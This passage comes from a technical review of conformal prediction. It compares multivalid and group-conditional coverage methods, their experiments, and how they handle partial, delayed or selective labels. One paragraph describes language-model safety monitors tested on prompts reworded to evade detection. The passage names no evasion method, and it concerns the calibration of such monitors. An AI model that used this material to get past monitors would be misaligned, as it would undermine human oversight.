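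Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, question the reliance on a fixed score. With a fixed score, the threshold can change the size of a prediction set but not its shape. If a model predicts two quantities whose errors are correlated in one group but not in another, a score that produces circles can't produce the tilted ellipse that would fit the first group, whatever the threshold. Their method chooses the shape and size of the set together so that the largest weighted coverage error is small. It can also calibrate with a sensitive attribute that is unavailable at prediction time. BatchGCP can't do this because it has to know which groups contain the new example.

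For groups, Bao and colleagues obtain an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ and note that this improves on $n^{-1/4}$. When groups overlap, however, their bound depends on the number of combinations of group memberships, which can reach $2^k$ for $k$ groups. The synthetic task above has 1,024 combinations, with about 15 calibration examples for each. Bao and colleagues report smaller prediction sets than existing methods at similar conditional coverage.

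*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) splits the gap between actual and intended conditional coverage into the error in estimating the score, the error from a finite calibration sample, and a mismatch between the threshold that calibration estimates and the one needed for conditional coverage. More calibration data reduces the sampling error but not the mismatch. BatchGCP has such a mismatch for an individual within a group whenever the right threshold isn't a sum of group terms. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) likewise describes plain pinball regression as limited in conditional coverage and unreliable even for marginal coverage when there are many features.

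This work mostly improves on BatchGCP's approach to group coverage. BatchMVP also requires correct coverage at each threshold, unlike the group guarantees of Gibbs and colleagues and of Bao and colleagues.

### Labels and shifts after deployment

MVP's online guarantee limits the coverage error over past rounds for any sequence of smooth score distributions. BatchMVP's guarantee applies to future examples, but only if they follow the distribution of the calibration sample. That assumption lets a batch method work without labels after deployment and without a learning period during use.

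Group coverage does protect against some shifts. In the two-group example with thresholds 0.192, 0.48 and 0.672, suppose the share of examples that belong to both groups rises from a third to a half, and the other two kinds fall to a quarter each. This multiplies the weight of every example by 0.75 for each group that contains it, so it is a combination of the group indicators. Overall coverage is then

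$$0.25\times0.96+0.25\times0.96+0.5\times0.84=0.90,$$

exactly the target. But coverage within A falls to 88%, because A now contains more of the examples with 84% coverage. The protection applies to the average over the shifted population, and only to shifts that the chosen family of groups or functions can express. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the same objection to the method of Gibbs and colleagues: the user has to know in advance what kind of shift to expect.

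No choice of groups helps if the distribution of labels given the features changes. Suppose BatchMVP has set a threshold of 0.18 for people who belong only to A, and after deployment their scores spread out to range from 0 to 0.24. Coverage for them drops from 90% to 75%. An online method that received the labels would record 25 misses in every 100 rounds instead of 10 and raise the threshold, though MVP might take a while if it had already accumulated a surplus of hits. The batch predictor receives no labels, so its coverage stays at 75% until someone recalibrates it on a new sample.

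## Measured performance and what the user must supply

Unlike the batch predictor, MVP can correct its thresholds during use, as long as labels keep arriving. Besides the comparisons with ACI on time series, Bastani and colleagues ran six experiments of their own, mostly against methods designed for exchangeable data. The target coverage was 90%, and MVP used 40 buckets. Several of these settings favour the older methods, so they test the disadvantages of the stronger guarantee as well as its benefits.

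### Learning the model from the same stream

The first experiment is a linear regression with 300 features and independent examples, and it starts without a trained model. MVP scores each new example with a least-squares fit to all the earlier ones, while split conformal prediction trains on every second example and calibrates on the rest. Over 500 trials of 2,000 rounds, MVP's coverage stayed closer to 90% and its intervals were narrower.

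The extra training data can explain the narrower intervals. With $p$ coefficients, $n$ training examples and normally distributed features, the variance of a least-squares prediction error is about $1+p/(n-p-1)$ times the noise variance. After 1,000 rounds, MVP has trained on about 1,000 examples and the split method on 500, so the split method's typical error is a third larger than MVP's. After 2,000 rounds, it is a tenth larger.

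Bastani and colleagues also let the split method train on every example, and it failed badly because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new examples. With 300 coefficients and 600 examples, the training residuals have about half the noise variance, while errors on new examples have about twice the noise variance. A threshold that covers 90% of the training residuals therefore covers only about 59% of the new errors. MVP avoids this because it scores each example before training on it. ACI can do the same, so the result is evidence for online calibration in general, not multivalid coverage in particular.

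### Groups with different noise levels

The second experiment keeps the 300 features and uses ten binary ones to define 20 overlapping groups. The first of these features adds 3.0 to the variance of the label noise when it equals 1, and each of the other nine adds 0.1. Bastani and colleagues ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds.

Split conformal prediction, which uses one threshold for all examples, undercovered the noisy half of the examples and overcovered the other half. The method of Barber and colleagues, which uses the largest threshold among an example's groups, overcovered every group except the noisy one. MVP's median coverage was on target in all 20 groups, and in each group the middle half of the trials lay within 0.21 percentage points of the median. Its intervals were also narrower than Barber and colleagues' in every group.

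The third experiment compares the same methods on the incomes of Californians in the 2018 census survey, with five racial groups and two sexes. Each of 100 trials used about 19,600 people. The split methods used the first 1,000 as calibration data, and MVP used them as a warm start, filling its records before the evaluation began. MVP again came close to the target in every group and produced the narrowest intervals. The single threshold undercovered some groups and overcovered others, and the largest-threshold method considerably overcovered three of the seven groups.

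The seven groups exclude the four smallest racial groups, so this result is little evidence of how MVP performs on small groups, where it was slow to converge in the comparison with GCACI.

A second limit is that Bastani and colleagues report coverage overall and by group, but not by group-bucket pair. The results are therefore good evidence for group coverage on independent data, but they leave the threshold half of the guarantee largely untested.

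### Shifted data and image labels

Two experiments change the data between calibration and evaluation. The first uses the NASA airfoil measurements, again with a resampled test half. Weighted split conformal prediction, a method by Tibshirani and colleagues, was given the exact resampling weights to correct its calibration sample. MVP used the same weights to resample the data for its warm start. Over 500 trials, MVP's coverage clustered more tightly around 90% than the weighted method's, with intervals of similar width.

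In the other experiment, neither method was given information about the shift. A quantile regression trained on about 39,000 Californians predicted the incomes of about 13,700 Pennsylvanians. Data from another 39,000 Californians was used to calibrate the split method and warm-start MVP. Over 50 trials, the split method clearly overcovered in Pennsylvania, while MVP's coverage was very close to 90%, with narrower intervals.

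MVP had an advantage in both tests because it received each label after its prediction and could adjust, while the split methods kept their initial calibration. These results show the value of feedback, and a marginal online method might have done as well.

The last experiment compares MVP with RAPS on ImageNet image classification, using the neural network ResNet-152 as the model. RAPS is a split conformal method with a score designed to keep the prediction sets small, and MVP used the same score. Both methods started from 1,000 labelled images and then made predictions for 30,000 others.

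| | Coverage | Average number of labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| MVP | 0.902 | 2.14 |
| RAPS | 0.905 | 2.05 |

The difference in coverage means little, because with 1,000 calibration images a split method's coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In this test, MVP's extra guarantee came with sets that were 4% larger, even though they covered slightly fewer images. This is possibly because MVP alternates between thresholds at the two ends of a bucket, whereas a split method can settle on one value in between.

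*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, a later paper by other researchers, tests MVP as a baseline for 50,000 rounds on ImageNet and on the airfoil data, with 50 repetitions. MVP's overall coverage approached the target on ImageNet even when the score function changed over time, and stayed near the target on the airfoil data when the features shifted after a third of the stream. These results support MVP's marginal coverage, but the experiments did not test coverage within groups.

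### Scores, buckets and named groups

MVP requires scores with a known upper limit because its proof relies on a threshold of 1 always producing a hit. If scores can exceed 1, an adversary can cause a miss even at that threshold, and MVP has no higher threshold to use.

The rescaling $s/(1+s)$ that Bastani and colleagues applied to the volatility scores makes the buckets very unequal in the original units. The bucket from 0.8 to 0.825 corresponds to original scores from 4 to 4.7, while the top bucket runs from 39 to infinity. Calibration within the top bucket therefore pools intervals of very different widths. The user can choose other bucket boundaries, since the method also works with buckets of unequal size.

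Setting the limit too high causes a different problem, because it makes the buckets too wide. Suppose a user predicts incomes and sets the largest possible error at \$1 million. Each of 40 buckets then spans \$25,000. If the right thresholds for different people range from \$30,000 to \$45,000, they all fall in the second bucket. MVP can satisfy the definition there by alternating between \$25,000 and almost \$50,000, neither of which is right for anyone. Bastani and colleagues report results only for 40 buckets, so their experiments don't show how sensitive the method is to the number of buckets.

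The user must also name the groups and know which ones each example belongs to before the prediction. If a hospital doesn't record a patient's ethnicity, MVP can't look up the records for the patient's ethnic group, and coverage within that group has no guarantee. The user can add a group during the run, but its records start at zero and the potential argument applies only to the rounds after it was added.

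### How many rounds each pair receives

Twenty groups and 40 buckets make 800 group-bucket pairs. If the groups don't overlap, 20,000 rounds give each pair an average of 25 rounds. If each example belongs to $k$ groups, every round counts towards $k$ pairs and the average rises to $25k$. The table applies this calculation to three of the experiments by Bastani and colleagues. The last column gives the standard deviation of coverage that chance alone would produce in a pair with the average number of rounds.

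| | Rounds | Groups | Groups per example | Average rounds per pair | Chance fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint groups | 20,000 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 6.0 points |
| Regression with unequal noise | 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 250 | 1.9 points |
| Californian incomes | 18,600 | 7 | about 2 | 130 | 2.6 points |
| Noisy trading days | 5,283 | 20 | 3.6 | 24 | 6.1 points |

Overlap between groups raises the average number of rounds per group-bucket pair without adding data, because the same round counts toward several pairs. The average also hides large differences between pairs. If MVP's thresholds stay in three buckets, each of 20 disjoint groups has about 333 rounds in each pair it uses and almost none in the others.

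To plan a deployment, a user can calculate how many rounds are needed to keep the chance fluctuation below a chosen level. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 900 rounds in a group-bucket pair. If the group makes up 2% of the stream and spreads evenly over three buckets, the stream must run for 135,000 rounds. The numerical bounds in MVP's theorems require far more.

Someone who needs only group coverage can use GCACI or POGO, which don't divide each group's rounds among buckets. The same group would then have 900 rounds in a stream of 45,000. Bharti and colleagues name calibration as a possible extension of POGO but have yet to develop it.

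### Partial and late labels

In the protocol, the learner receives the true label after every round. To update its records, MVP requires only an indication of whether the set contained that label. The label itself is needed only to retrain the model.

Under semi-bandit feedback, the learner sees the label only when its prediction set contains it. For example, a shopper may pick the right product from a list of suggestions or report that it isn't there. A missing label means a miss, so MVP can run unchanged and keeps its guarantee for groups and thresholds. If the scores need added noise to make them smooth, the learner can subtract that noise from the threshold instead, which gives the same hits and misses. If the learner skipped the rounds without a label, it would record only hits, every bucket would appear to overcover, and the threshold would fall to 0.

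The semi-bandit paper's algorithm, OCP-Unlock+, instead draws each threshold at random from a fixed list, favouring those with a good record. A revealed label shows how every threshold on the list would have performed, and a miss shows that all lower thresholds would have missed too. The guarantee limits only the overall miss rate, and it is loose at the scale of the ImageNet test, where one term alone allows about 36 extra percentage points of misses.

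In that test, MVP produced smaller prediction sets than OCP-Unlock+, which the paper attributes to MVP's access to every label. But MVP's published update uses only whether the set contained the label, so the difference may come from the algorithms rather than the feedback.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* considers a harsher case, in which the learner either issues a set or requests the label in each round, and never finds out whether an issued set was right. Some safety monitors for language models work this way. A classifier that takes little compute checks most prompts and passes the others to a person.

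The paper's algorithm requests labels at random. In a test on a monitor that sorted 6,404 prompts, reworded to evade detection, into 14 categories, it requested them in about 5% of rounds. With 64 possible thresholds, the sets held 2.99 categories on average and overall coverage was 72%. Every label request counts as a miss in that figure, so coverage among the sets issued was about 76%. The guarantee is again for overall coverage. The paper's table comparing this method with five others for partial labels lists only regret and overall coverage guarantees, with none for groups or thresholds.

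MVP could also use labels requested at random, updating its records in only 5% of rounds, say, and checking the threshold it would have played there. Its guarantee then covers those rounds, which are a fair sample of all the rounds in each pair. But a pair with 1,000 rounds has only about 50 labelled ones, so sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. If labels are missing for a reason related to the outcome, the labelled rounds are not a fair sample. For instance, a lender that sees repayments only from approved applicants can't check coverage among those it refused.

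Labels can also arrive late. A forecaster who predicts demand a week ahead must wait a week to score each forecast and issue more in the meantime. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) treats this case separately from missing labels and examines whether the information is still useful when it arrives. It studies ACI, which has a single marginal target.

A user can handle a fixed delay in labels by running several copies of MVP in rotation. With seven copies, each makes every seventh daily forecast and receives the label for that forecast before making its next one. The copies' coverage errors can add up, which raises the un-normalised bound by a factor of $\sqrt7$, or about 2.6. Each copy also adapts more slowly to changes because it receives only a seventh of the data.

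### Groups that stop arriving

Predictions can influence which cases arrive next. Suppose a clinic predicts patients' recovery times, and its early prediction sets for one group often miss the true time. Members of that group may then go elsewhere. MVP allows for this because the adversary in its protocol sees all past thresholds before choosing the next example, so the guarantee still holds for the patients who come.

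The guarantee is weak, however, for the group that stays away, because the allowed error is larger for a pair with fewer rounds. Suppose 40 members arrive before the group stops coming, all with thresholds in the same bucket, and the sets contain the truth for 28 of them, giving 70% coverage. With $\kappa=0.1$, the allowance $f(n)/n$ at 40 rounds is 33 percentage points, even before multiplying by the constant from the theorem. Coverage 20 points below the 90% target therefore satisfies the definition.

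If more members of the group had come, MVP would have recorded more misses and raised its thresholds. MVP doesn't seek out cases from groups with few rounds, and people who stay away aren't recorded. A user who looks only at coverage could mistake an untested group for one that was tested and showed no problem, so the user also needs to monitor the number of rounds for each group.

Selection within a group has a similar effect. If the clinic's predictions lead severely ill patients to choose another hospital, 90% coverage among the remaining mild cases is not evidence of coverage for the severe ones. Defining severe cases as a separate group would at least show that they are missing.

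### Claims in generated biographies

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, applied the batch form of group coverage to text from language models. They generated biographies of 8,541 people with two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, then split each biography into separate claims and gave each claim a confidence score. Their conformal methods delete claims that score below a cut-off, so that all the remaining claims are true in a chosen share of biographies, such as 90%.

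In the earlier notation, the nonconformity score $s$ is the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims, and $q$ is the chosen cut-off. The text is free of false claims when $s\le q$. A higher cut-off makes the text safer but shorter.

Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes, and pairs of attributes, of the people in the biographies. Ordinary conformal methods met the coverage target over all biographies, but their average coverage error across the groups reached ten percentage points in some settings. Adding group information reduced this error with both models and all three ways of scoring confidence. Liu and Wu call this multivalid coverage, but they condition only on the group, not on the cut-off.

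Some of the measured error is noise. Each test set held about 1,700 biographies, so a group with 5% of them had about 85. At an 80% coverage target, the measured coverage of a group that size has a standard deviation of more than four percentage points from chance alone. A language model judged which claims were true, and its mistakes also affect every coverage figure.

The gains were larger for the related task of estimating the probability that each claim is true, which involves calibrating a mean rather than coverage. The table shows results for Llama when the confidence score is the share of repeated biographies that contain the same claim. The error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of true claims.

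| | All claims | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the score | 0.00022 | 0.00636 | 0.05791 |
| The same with group memberships added | 0.00015 | 0.00111 | 0.00628 |

Expressed as a square root, the typical gap in the worst group fell from 24 percentage points with the first method, which had looked almost perfect over all claims, to 8.

Group guarantees may also require deleting more claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes this as a typical drawback of stronger guarantees and combines several language models to keep more of the text. How many more claims are deleted depends on what the group method is compared with. A user who raised one cut-off for everyone until the worst group reached 90% would needlessly delete claims from all the other groups, which separate adjustments can avoid.
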